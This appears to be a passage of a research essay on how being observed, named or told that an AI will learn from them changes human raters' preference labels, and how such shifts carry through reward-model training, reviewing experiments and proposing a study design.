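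In 2010 the BMJ told some reviewers that it might post their signed reviews on its website. EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), a summary by an association of science editors, reports no important effect on the quality of reviews. But the prospect of publication may have reduced the number of people willing to review and increased the time reviewers took. The BMJ decided that the ethical case for openness outweighed these drawbacks.

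The trials suggest that naming peer reviewers makes them slightly more careful or has no effect. They probably understate the effect of full anonymity, because editors choose the reviewers and know who they are even when authors don't, so a careless anonymous reviewer can still lose an editor's respect. AI raters are in a similar position when a vendor hides their names from the AI company but keeps them in its own records. The trials therefore offer some evidence of how raters' work would change if the company could also see their names, but little evidence of how it would change if even the vendor couldn't identify them.

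The word "open" also covers several audiences. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of trials, uses "open peer review" for revealing the reviewer's name to the authors, to other reviewers or to the public. There is no obvious reason to expect the same effect from each audience. Authors may later review the reviewer's own papers, other reviewers can notice a missed error, and members of the public may not care about the paper at all.

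Competition may also matter. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes a theoretical model by Bianchi and Squazzoni in which naming reviewers made the process worse when they competed with each other and cared a lot about status. Bianchi and Squazzoni call the result "only abstract and highly hypothetical", and the trials haven't found such harm. But medical reviewers don't usually compete for the same paid work, whereas contributors to a platform like Outlier do.

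### Guessing what the audience wants

The different results make more sense given what each audience wants. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, people shifted their opinions towards a partner's when they knew the partner's views, and thought in more complex ways when they expected to face a partner whose views they didn't know. Freelancers and eBay sellers want a good score, and the people who rate them know it. Researchers who submit a paper also want a favourable recommendation, but the editor wants a careful review and may not have an opinion of the paper yet. A reviewer thinking of both the researchers and the editor might write a more thorough and kinder review, as reviewers did at the British Journal of Psychiatry.

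This explanation is plausible, but the marketplace and peer-review studies didn't test it. The people who received the scores always wanted high ones, so the studies can't separate a general tendency to be kind from a tendency to agree with the audience. The explanation also doesn't account for the first BMJ trial, in which named reviewers didn't make more generous recommendations. Perhaps those reviewers were already careful, or thought less about how authors would see them.

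The Virginia Tech thesis on interviewers' performance is more useful here because accountable raters in it became harsher when they had heard the supervisor's negative opinion. An AI company that looked only for unusually kind labels could therefore miss most of the effect of naming its raters.

Naming raters can also give them a reason to be honest. Yelp awards badges to its top reviewers and lets anyone see the distribution of each reviewer's scores. Filippas and colleagues suggest that reviewers take part partly to earn a reputation for good, honest reviews. In their model, this raises $b$, the benefit of telling the truth. A named rater who gives every restaurant five stars, or always favours a friend's business, is also easier to catch. Whether people who rate AI systems would benefit from such a reputation depends on who awards it. If the vendor awards it for agreeing with the vendor's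 own reviewers, raters have more reason to copy those reviewers.

An AI company deciding whether to name its raters may therefore have to choose between two kinds of error. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, treats each review as the true quality of what somebody is rating plus an error:

$$\hat r_{it} = r_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

An influence on people who review sellers can shift their average error, make their errors more variable, or make one review's error depend on another's. Sterner finds that measures against one of these problems often make another worse. Strict checks on who can post, for example, may keep out fake reviews but leave too few genuine ones.

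Suppose anonymous raters score responses on a ten-point scale with no overall bias, but make random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Named raters take more care, so their random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, but they also score half a point too high on average to please a reviewer. For a single label, the typical error is 2.0 points for anonymous raters and about 1.6 for named ones. For the average of 25 raters, it is 0.4 points for anonymous raters and about 0.6 for named ones, because the half-point bias doesn't average out. With these invented numbers, a company should name its raters if it buys one label per response and keep them anonymous if it can afford 25.

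## What have experiments on data labellers found?

Most experiments on labelling work measured how many labels people produced or how often they were right, both of which reflect how carefully people worked. No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether being observed or identifiable changes which AI responses raters label as better. The closest evidence comes from research on moral judgements, where people had an audience and there was no answer key.

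### More labels and more accurate ones

In *Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency*, Huang and Fu (2013) gave crowdworkers an image-labelling task. Workers produced more labels when they could compare theirs with another worker's, and more still when they also shared demographic information with their colleagues. As with the Michigan mailings about turnout, people apparently put in more effort for an audience that had no control over their income.

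Seeing someone else's labels can also give a worker ideas, so part of the first increase may not come from feeling observed. More labels don't necessarily mean better work either, since a worker can tag a photograph of a dog with "animal", "pet" and "mammal" without looking at it any more closely. In preference labelling, extra effort would mean reading both responses to the end, and a rater who did that might finish fewer pairs in an hour.

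Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, measured accuracy instead. They compared social, financial and mixed incentives on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they predicted other workers' answers to the same questions.

This makes sense for questions with a right answer. A worker who wants to predict what others will say about 17 times 24 should do the multiplication, because most careful people will arrive at 408. But if the question is whether a chatbot should discuss the 2020 election, the same scheme that produced the most careful work would give workers a reason to report what they expect the majority to say, even if they disagree. Raters have a weaker version of this incentive if they know that a vendor checks them for agreement with each other, or if they face golden questions (hidden items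 with a known answer) whose "known" answer is really an opinion.

### Moral judgements with an audience

A rater who decides whether a chatbot should have helped with a risky request is making a moral judgement. Psychologists have studied whether an audience changes such judgements, mostly with dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others.

In *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) gave 48 students in South Korea 50 dilemmas, 20 of which involved direct bodily harm. Half of the students were told that a technical fault might lose their data, so two experimenters would follow their answers on a second screen and write them down. These students also saw the room where the experimenters sat. The other half met the same two experimenters, but without the second screen, and were told that their answers would stay encrypted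 and anonymous. Nobody actually watched either group.

Students who believed they were being watched rejected the harm in 64.0 per cent of the direct-harm dilemmas, compared with 52.3 per cent among students who didn't. They also took longer to answer (3.2 seconds against 2.6) and felt less sure of their answers. Believing they were watched didn't change their choices on 15 dilemmas with no moral content. Lee and colleagues think the students wanted to seem warm, since people tend to see somebody who refuses to do harm as kind and trustworthy. If raters reacted the same way, being watched would lead them to favour cautious answers and refusals even if no employer had asked for them.

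But a 2026 attempt by Szumowska and colleagues to repeat the experiment failed. It is listed in FORRT's *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, the study's entry in an online atlas of replications. Lee and colleagues had relied on an interaction, meaning that observers changed answers to some kinds of dilemma more than others. In the new data this interaction was close to zero (p = 0.768, against 0.014 in the original). Judging from the published statistics, the new study had about 156 participants, more than three times as many as the original. The figures FORRT quotes don't rule out a small shift across all the dilemmas, but they don't support the original claim.

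Failed replications are common. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues retested claims from 164 papers and got a significant result in the same direction for about half of them. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. This is a reason to be cautious about any single small experiment, including the one in which students graded their own essays about Mars.

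The students in Seoul and elsewhere did not know what their observers thought about the dilemmas. Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, studied what happens when people can guess. In one experiment, detailed in Rom's doctoral thesis, *Impression Formation and Impression Management* (2017), 200 Americans imagined applying for a job as a military doctor, then judged whether a surgeon could let one patient die to save five others. On a scale from 1 to 7, acceptance of the harm averaged 4.36 when the job description stressed ambition and independence, and 3.21 when it stressed sensitivity to patients.

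Those applicants might have been hiding their opinions, or the job description might have changed how they thought about the question. The next experiment separated these two explanations. Another 200 people imagined interviewing for a prestigious scholarship from a foundation that wanted either good-natured, helpful scholars or skilled, ambitious ones. They read a dilemma about a vaccine and gave three answers: the one they thought the interviewers expected, the one they would give privately, and the one they would give in front of the interviewers. Higher numbers mean more acceptance of harm for a better overall result.

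| Answer | Foundation values warmth | Foundation values competence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the interviewers expect | 4.60 | 5.64 | 1.04 |
| Private | 5.28 | 5.16 | −0.12 |
| In front of the interviewers | 4.37 | 5.40 | 1.03 |

Public answers differed between the groups by almost exactly as much as the expected answers did, while private answers hardly differed. People changed what they said in public, with very little sign that they changed their minds. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, by contrast, some people seemed to have persuaded themselves before they answered.

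The interview was imaginary, and participants earned 25 cents whatever they said. Asking for a private and a public answer in the same sitting also encourages people to give different ones. The results may reflect how people think they would behave more than how they actually behave. Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, found a similar pattern among Chinese students. Students rejected harm more after preparing for an interview for a job that called for warmth, and accepted it more if the job called for competence.

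If these results hold up, an audience matters mainly when people think they know what it wants. Tetlock and colleagues found the same for political opinions. Recording a rater's screen might therefore have little effect on preference labels until the rater forms an idea of what the person watching the recording wants. Nobody has tested this on raters. *Moral Dilemmas Under Observation* (Vurgun and Vives, 2025) proposed a related online study that would show people pictures of watching eyes while they answered moral dilemmas, but such pictures have not had consistent effects, according to Lee and colleagues.

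### Labels that move with nobody watching

Preference labels also change for reasons unrelated to an audience. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, recruited people online to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both videos, but in one it drove faster and in the other it left more room for error. Before they started, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither.

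People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the car drive well did (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for cautious driving than the weaker one.

The evidence is modest, since neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no introductory video. Each group had only 46 members after Dandekar and colleagues removed the data of 113 of the 259 participants, mostly because of failed quality checks, and balanced the groups. They also counted only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Still, the participants had a good reason to change their labels. Driving fast along a cliff is sensible for an expert and unwise for a learner, so a rater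 who thinks the car is clumsy should prefer the longer road, and the two groups could disagree even if both answered honestly.

Labels also depend on the rule a rater applies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a driving game in which each move loses one point, each coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose a rater compares two clips of three moves each. In the first, the car collects two coins while driving away from the goal and scores −1. In the second, it drives straight towards the goal and scores −3. A rater who adds up the points in the clips should prefer the first. But the first car ends its clip six moves further from the goal than the second, so it will lose six more points getting there and finish four points behind. A rater who asks which car made better decisions should therefore prefer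 the second.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one rule or the other without changing what they valued. People followed the chosen rule closely when the screen displayed the relevant score for each clip, or when they had been trained in the rule. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some rules and settings. In a follow-up experiment, people who had to apply their training to a new task failed to follow one of the rules, perhaps because the process had tired them.

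These particular rules matter less for chatbots, because a rater usually judges a single answer rather than a long series of moves. But the result still means that an experiment on observation has to use the same instructions, training and wording in every condition.

### When the same rater disagrees with themselves

A more basic problem is that raters sometimes score the same thing inconsistently. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

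Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference, and that in another 14 the rater had formed a preference on the spot. They selected these cases because the scores disagreed, so the proportions don't show how common such labels are in general. A better guide is how often the same person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart, which happened in about 20 per cent of such pairs in PRISM. The figure was 36 per cent in PluriHarms, a second dataset in which raters scored how harmful requests were, though with a looser definition of "similar". One PluriHarms rater gave a score of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

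Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and did well on clear-cut items. This suggests that carelessness is not the only cause and that closer supervision might not fix the problem. The researchers also could not predict who would be inconsistent from people's demographics, politics or psychological traits.

The errors also skewed towards lower harm ratings. The more inconsistent raters in PluriHarms judged requests to be less harmful, so removing them flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report a 13.2-point shift in mean ratings, but in their detailed results this figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half as much.

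The labels that remain are not necessarily correct. A person who rates almost everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may favour strict raters because they are strict. The filter also changes whose opinions count. If the removed raters were not only less consistent but also sincerely more permissive, the new majority represents a different group of people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would lead to better reward models.

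Blair and colleagues' definition of bias in surveys is hard to apply to the rater who scored the same answer 87 and 54. The definition assumes a true score that a reviewer's presence could distort, and this rater may not have one. The average of the two scores would not represent an opinion the rater ever held.

Even a rater with no settled view has some chance of choosing response A in private and some chance of choosing it when a reviewer can see the label. An experiment can measure the difference between those chances without assuming that either one reflects the rater's true view. The experiment can't establish by itself which condition gives better labels, because that depends on what the labels are for.

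Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a way to write this down. Their subject is stress, but the formula works for any condition that affects raters. Let $s$ be the rater's state, and let $r(x, y \mid s)$ be how much a rater in that state likes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that the rater prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ is then:

$$p_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y \mid s) - r(x, y' \mid s)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

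Suppose that knowing a reviewer will see the label adds 0.2 units to the appeal of the response the reviewer prefers. If the two responses are otherwise equally attractive, the rater's chance of choosing the reviewer's favourite rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If the rater already prefers that response by 3 units, as might happen with the goldfish poem that follows its rule, the chance rises only from 95.3 to 96.1 per cent. Pressure therefore has the most effect on close calls, where raters are also least likely to have settled preferences, so the labels most open to pressure are probably those where it is least clear that a true answer exists.

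Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish a rater state shift, a lasting change in the rater, from a rater state confound, which occurs when that change affects the label. If a tired or nervous rater still picks the same response, only a shift has occurred. Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlate, in which case a thousand labels contain less information than a thousand independent ones would.

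Outsiders can't easily check for any of this in existing data. Public preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses and the label, sometimes with a rater code, but rarely anything about workload, breaks or earlier tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose an audit with five predictions and minimum effect sizes, and say which predictions would need companies' own records to test. They also suggest that strain from moderating harmful content could affect a worker's later preference ranking for the same vendor. Fear of a reviewer might also carry over, so a rater who lost work over a label on one project could be more cautious on the next, where no one is checking.

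### A design for the missing experiment

An experiment could settle much of this without a hidden true answer. Researchers would ask people who already rate chatbots for pay to give their own judgement on 50 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response would answer a contested question directly and the other would politely decline. The researchers would run a pilot to choose pairs that divide raters roughly evenly.

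The researchers would also need two reviewers who really disagree, one who likes direct answers and one who prefers chatbots to decline. They would randomly assign each rater to one of the reviewers and tell the rater that reviewer's view. They would also randomly assign each rater to one of four conditions.

| Condition | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|
| Private | The reviewer never sees them, and nobody can link them to the rater |
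| Observed | The reviewer watches a recording of the session but can't find out whose it is |
| Named | The reviewer sees the labels with the rater's name but has no say over pay or work |
| Named and dependent | The reviewer sees the labels and the name, and decides who gets more work |

Raters would hear only true statements, so the researchers wouldn't have to invent a technical fault as Lee and colleagues did. Raters would earn the same for the session itself in every condition.

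A label counts as a match if the rater chose the response that their reviewer would like. Half of the raters get each reviewer, so if raters ignore the reviewers, the expected match rate is 50 per cent, whatever the raters think of chatbots that decline. A higher rate in the private condition would mean that just hearing the reviewer's view influences people. Any further rise in the other conditions would come from what the reviewer can see or do.

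This arrangement also helps distinguish raters taking more care from raters adopting their reviewer's opinions. Closer reading might change many labels, but there is no reason it should move them towards the views of whichever reviewer a rater happened to get. To measure care directly, the researchers could add ten items with checkable answers, such as 17 times 24, and repeat ten of the contested pairs later in the session. If named raters got more of the checkable items right and contradicted themselves less on the repeated pairs, but still agreed with their reviewer half of the time, naming them would have made them more careful without shifting their opinions towards the reviewer's.

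The number of raters depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to find. Suppose they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the match rate from 50 to 55 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If every label came from a different person, each condition would need about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570 \text{ labels}$$

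Here $p$ is the starting rate, 0.5, and $\Delta$ is the rise, 0.05. The value 1.96 limits false alarms, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise.

Fifty labels from one person contain less information than one label each from fifty people, because someone who dislikes evasive chatbots will dislike them in pair after pair. If $m$ is the number of labels per rater and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels by the same rater, the required number of labels grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each condition needs about 5,420 labels, or 109 raters.

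| Labels per rater | Raters per condition | Labels per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 228 | 2,280 |
| 50 | 109 | 5,450 |
| 200 | 86 | 17,200 |

Asking each rater for more labels soon stops helping. A study would still need 79 raters to detect a five-point shift, even with unlimited labels from each. Detecting a two-point shift would take about 677 raters per condition with 50 labels each.

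The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and may be too low for pairs that all involve the same issue. At 0.20, the experiment would need 340 raters per condition. To reduce that number, the researchers could have every rater privately label 50 similar pairs as a baseline before learning about the reviewer. If a rater's general leaning stays the same across both blocks, the researchers can adjust for it, and about 50 raters per condition would be enough with either correlation. But switching from private to reviewed work may make the purpose of the experiment obvious.

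Comparing three conditions with the private one increases the chance of a false positive. The standard correction for this raises the requirement from 109 raters per condition to 145, or 580 in total. With the 20 extra items and without the baseline block, these raters would provide 40,600 labels. At three minutes a label and $15 an hour, the median wage in the American survey of data workers, the labels would cost about $30,000. AI companies pay vendors far more for ordinary batches of preference data.

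Raters might quit if they learn that a reviewer will see their names, much as some peer reviewers refused to sign their reviews in the psychiatry journal's trial. The researchers should therefore assign raters to conditions before they can decline, and report how many leave each condition. At the end, they should also ask all raters who they thought could see their labels, because the private condition works only if raters believe their labels are private.

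University researchers could run the first three conditions with people they recruit online. The fourth is harder for them because offering someone one more survey is not much like offering them a job. A vendor or an AI company could offer continued work, and already has the raters, reviewers and labelling software.

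## Do people answer differently when they know an AI will learn from them?

A rater may change a label even if no reviewer will see it, because the label will help train a model. Someone who likes blunt answers might pick the response that declines to discuss the 2020 election, thinking that a chatbot with millions of users should stay out of politics. The label then records how the rater wants the chatbot to behave, which may differ from what the rater prefers to read. The best evidence that people do something like this comes from a bargaining game.

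### Rejecting money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, two people have a sum of money to divide, such as $10. The proposer suggests a split, and if the responder accepts it, each person gets the agreed amount; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept even $1, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 per cent of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people reject more low offers when they think an AI will learn from their choices. People recruited online played 24 rounds as the responder, with offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session. As a reminder, every round showed these participants a picture of a webcam and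 the words "Offer used to train AI". The 103 people in the control group played the same game but were told nothing about training.

The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the other group did (p = 0.01) and about as many of the fair ones. Based on the published test statistics, the groups differed by about 0.36 standard deviations on unfair offers, a fairly small effect.

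The second experiment found a larger difference. In it, 127 people trained an AI they expected to meet, 107 trained an AI that only other participants would meet, and a control group of 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.6 standard deviations for people who would meet the AI and 0.7 for people who would not. They also rejected more offers of $4, which the researchers had classed as fair, so they seem to have raised their standard for an acceptable offer.

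Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5 per cent of what the person had earned in it, so rejecting $3 cost 15 cents if that round was picked. If every amount appeared equally often, someone who rejected all the unfair offers gave up about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake. But a small cost is realistic for raters, who usually lose nothing by choosing one chatbot response over another.

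*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to a WashU press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Across the five experiments, people changed their choices in ways that would teach an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they themselves could benefit.

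### Profit, appearances or fairness?

People who expect to meet the AI have a selfish reason to reject low offers. If it learns that people refuse $2, it may offer them more in the follow-up session, where the bonus was three times as large. But people who trained the AI for others rejected unfair offers about as often as people who would meet it themselves. Hoping for better offers can't explain why people changed their choices for an AI they would never meet, though these groups were too small to rule out a modest extra effect of self-interest.

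Treiman and colleagues raise the possibility that participants hoped others would do the same for them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the project, reports that the results were remarkably similar among people who were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI they trained. This makes the explanation less likely, because no other participant would have a favour to return.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, made participants choose between profit and fairness. In three further experiments, they told some participants that their responses would train an AI, which would then respond to proposals from them or from other participants in a later session. For someone who is offered $2 and will later make proposals to the AI, accepting earns money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers, so they can keep more later. Rejecting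 the offer loses money both times, but participants still rejected unfair offers.

The experiments do much less to rule out that participants wanted to appear fair to the researchers. The researchers recorded the control group's choices too, so recording alone can't explain the difference. But someone who hears that an AI will learn from their choices may suspect that people will examine those choices more closely, and a picture of a webcam could add to that suspicion. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers removed the picture in one experiment, and people were still willing to give up money. The picture therefore isn't necessary for the effect. But participants knew they were in a study and may have guessed that the researchers hoped to see fair behaviour.

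A stronger test would vary training and anonymity separately. Researchers could tell half of the participants, truthfully, that their choices will train an AI. Within each half, they could collect some people's choices under their names and the rest anonymously. If people only want to look fair, hearing about the training should make little difference to the anonymous choices. If they want to teach the AI, hearing about the training should change their choices about as much with or without names.

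Treiman and colleagues favour the explanation that people want AI to be fair. This fits most of their results, but it doesn't easily explain the condition in which nobody would meet the AI, since its fairness would then benefit no one in the study. Perhaps participants cared about the principle, or didn't consider who would meet the AI. The researchers did not ask them about their motives, and Kool told WashU that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, participants who read the words "used to train AI" may mainly have been reminded of standards they already held.

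### Training that affects strangers

An earlier experiment gives another reason to doubt that concern for strangers explains the change. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) paired up students in Frankfurt. One member of each pair, the chooser, made 30 decisions about how to divide points worth real money, while the other, the receiver, had no say. An algorithm then learned from those decisions and made a 31st on the chooser's behalf, which also counted for payment.

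The researchers varied who else the training would affect. The table shows how often choosers in each group took the selfish option, which paid them at least as much as the alternative.

| Who the training affected | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| Only the current pair | 70.3% |
| Also a future pair of strangers | 71.1% |
| Also a future pair, with the chooser receiving half of the future chooser's payment | 73.0% |
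| Also a future pair, with an even chance that the chooser would receive half of the future receiver's payment instead | 58.7% |
| Only the current pair, with an even chance that the algorithm's payments to the two would be swapped | 63.9% |

Choosers became less selfish when they might end up with a share of the future receiver's payment, but not when they learned that their decisions would also affect strangers. This was partly self-interest, but Klockmann and colleagues calculate that someone who cared only about money would still have taken the selfish option 80 per cent of the time in the group that might receive a share. They suggest that people considered the receivers' interests only once they could imagine being in the same position.

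The Frankfurt experiment contradicts the ultimatum-game results less directly than it may seem to, because every chooser knew that an algorithm would learn from their decisions. The experiment therefore can't show whether that knowledge had already made all of them fairer. With only about 30 choosers in each group, it also can't rule out that knowing the algorithm would affect strangers reduced selfish choices by as much as seven percentage points. Still, the results make it risky to assume that raters will label more responsibly just because they know that a model will affect other people.

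### Quick reactions and lasting habits

The rejections in Treiman and colleagues' 2025 experiments don't alone show whether participants acted on intuition or deliberation. Treiman and colleagues interpret them as intuitive, because participants who had worked out how to earn the most would have accepted the unfair offers. But a participant could also have thought hard, decided that an AI should not accept unfair treatment, and rejected the offer for that reason.

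Other research on the ultimatum game is divided. Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to accept unfair offers, which supports the view that rejection is a quick reaction. But *Fairness, not Emotion, Drives Socioeconomic Decision Making* (2024) reports that people took longer to reject offers than to accept them, perhaps because they had to suppress an impulse to take the money. In the Frankfurt experiment, choosers who might receive the future receiver's share were fairer and slower. They took 13.9 seconds per decision, compared with 9.9 for those who were sure to get the future chooser's share.

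Why people answer differently when they are training an AI matters for how companies instruct their raters. If people react without much thought, giving them more time might bring their labels closer to what they would choose for themselves. If they have deliberately decided what the AI should learn, more time could move their labels further from those choices.

People can also keep behaving differently after they stop training an AI. In the 2024 study, Treiman and colleagues invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept to their changed behaviour. Kool told GovTech that their first session had lasted only about five minutes and that they returned two or three days later. The researchers think a habit had formed. Participants might also have wanted to be consistent, or not fully believed that the training was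 over.

If raters behave in the same way, a company can't remove this effect just by telling them that a new batch of labels is for a different purpose. Someone who has spent a week training a chatbot to be cautious may keep preferring cautious answers when the company asks which of two finished models people enjoy more. To avoid this, the company could have people who haven't worked on training compare the finished models.

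### Are people polite to computers?

People might also soften their judgement to be polite to the machine itself. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested this in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants completed a task with a computer and then rated its performance on the same machine, on an identical one or on paper. Those who rated it on the same machine gave higher ratings, and their ratings varied less from person to person. The computer communicated in text in the first experiment and by voice in the second.

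*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text version with 132 people in the Netherlands. A computer taught them 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. They then rated it on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair", either on that computer or on an identical one in the next room. In the original experiment, which Nass and other colleagues first published in 1994, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. In the replication, it was 5.7 on both.

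The replication had several times as many participants, so it deserves more weight. Heyselaar suggests that people were polite to computers in the early 1990s because a machine that behaved socially was still a novelty. The replication's participants may instead have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers are connected. Both of the replication's average ratings were close to the original study's polite average, which fits this explanation too, but ratings from different countries almost thirty years apart are hard to compare.

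People may make less effort for a machine than for a person, even if they are sometimes polite to machines. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or engage an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer.

A modern chatbot is much more like a person than the desktop computers in these experiments, so the failed replication doesn't settle how people treat chatbots. Politeness, if it affects ratings at all, probably does so when users rate an answer inside the chat, especially if the chatbot has just asked whether it was helpful. Paid raters usually compare responses on a separate screen and often don't know which model wrote them, so they have little reason to be polite.

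### Why anonymity would not remove the change

Raters who want to teach a model can do so anonymously, as long as their labels go into the training data. If teaching is the motive, anonymous labels would still differ from the raters' own taste. A company that saw no change after making its labels anonymous could wrongly conclude that raters were reporting what they would like to read.

A rater may sincerely enjoy blunt political answers and also think chatbots should avoid them. Their label then depends on whether they think they are being asked which answer they like or how a chatbot should answer. A rater who chose the cautious answer to please a reviewer could give the same label for a different reason.

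Anonymity could even make some teaching worse, because people who want to sabotage a model have less reason to hold back if no one can trace the data to them. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recall that users deliberately taught it to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and the account had to close within 16 hours.

Whether a company should want raters to try to teach the model depends on what the company wants to learn. If it treats raters as an authority on how the model should behave, it needs their considered view of what the model should learn. But if it wants evidence of what people like or do, labels meant to teach the model will mislead it. Treiman gave GovTech the example of people who drive especially carefully because they know a self-driving car will learn from them. In St. Louis, where drivers often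 run short yellow lights, a car trained on that careful driving might be more dangerous than one that drives as the locals do.

The problem affects clicks and viewing times as well as paid labels, because companies learn from those too. Treiman told GovTech that she deliberately swipes past some videos quickly so that social media algorithms will show her fewer like them. An algorithm that treats every quick swipe as boredom would be wrong about why she swiped, but it would still show her fewer of those videos.

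A company that collects preference labels can at least make clear whether it wants raters to report their own taste ("Which answer would you rather receive?") or to teach the chatbot ("Which answer should the chatbot give to everyone?"). Rewording the question may not be enough, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that it influenced people less reliably than training did. But the company could ask the same raters both questions about the same responses and see how often their answers differ.

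## How far does a shift in labels carry into a trained model or an evaluation?

Companies usually fit a reward model to many thousands of labels, or add them up to rank finished models. Either step can reduce or increase the effect of distorted labels, depending mainly on whether raters err in the same direction.

### From a share of votes to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It is also the basis of the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for a rater's state. Solved for the gap between the scores of responses A and B, it gives:

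$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of raters who prefer A. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. If 60 per cent prefer A, it is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

Suppose A answers the question about the 2020 election directly and B politely declines, and that 60 per cent of raters would choose A if they read both carefully and reported their honest view. Unwatched raters read carefully on 70 per cent of items and guess on the rest, so the recorded share for A is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50, or 57 per cent. Watched raters read carefully on 90 per cent of items, but some who prefer A choose B because they think the reviewer wants caution. Their careful labels split evenly, as their guesses do, so the recorded share for A is 50 per cent.

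The next step is to train the chatbot on these rewards. In the ideal case described by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. The last row of the table assumes that $\lambda$ is 0.2, that the chatbot can give only these two responses, and that it gave them equally often before training.

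| | True preferences | Unwatched raters | Watched raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items read carefully | All | 70% | 90% |
| Careful labels that favour A | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| All labels that favour A | 60% | 57% | 50% |
| Reward gap | 0.405 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Chance that the trained chatbot gives A | 88% | 80% | 50% |

The watched labels are more careful and, individually, slightly more accurate. If only people who prefer A misreport, 86 per cent of watched labels match the rater's real preference, compared with 85 per cent of unwatched ones. But the overall result from the watched labels is further from the truth, because the misreports all favour B, while guesses err in both directions and largely cancel out.

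Guessing pulls the share towards 50 per cent but can't push it past, so the gap shrinks but training still favours A. The developers could make up for much of the loss by lowering $\lambda$, which makes training respond more strongly to small gaps. A shared shift, however, can push the share past 50 per cent. If the watched raters' careful labels had shifted by 15 points instead of 10, the recorded share would be 45.5 per cent and training would favour B.

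Collecting more labels reduces only random error. With 100 unwatched labels, the share has a standard error of about five points, so B will sometimes come out ahead by luck. With 10,000, the standard error is half a point and A reliably comes out ahead, although the gap stays at 0.28 unless someone corrects for the guesses. With 10,000 watched labels, the company can be very confident that A and B are tied even though they aren't.

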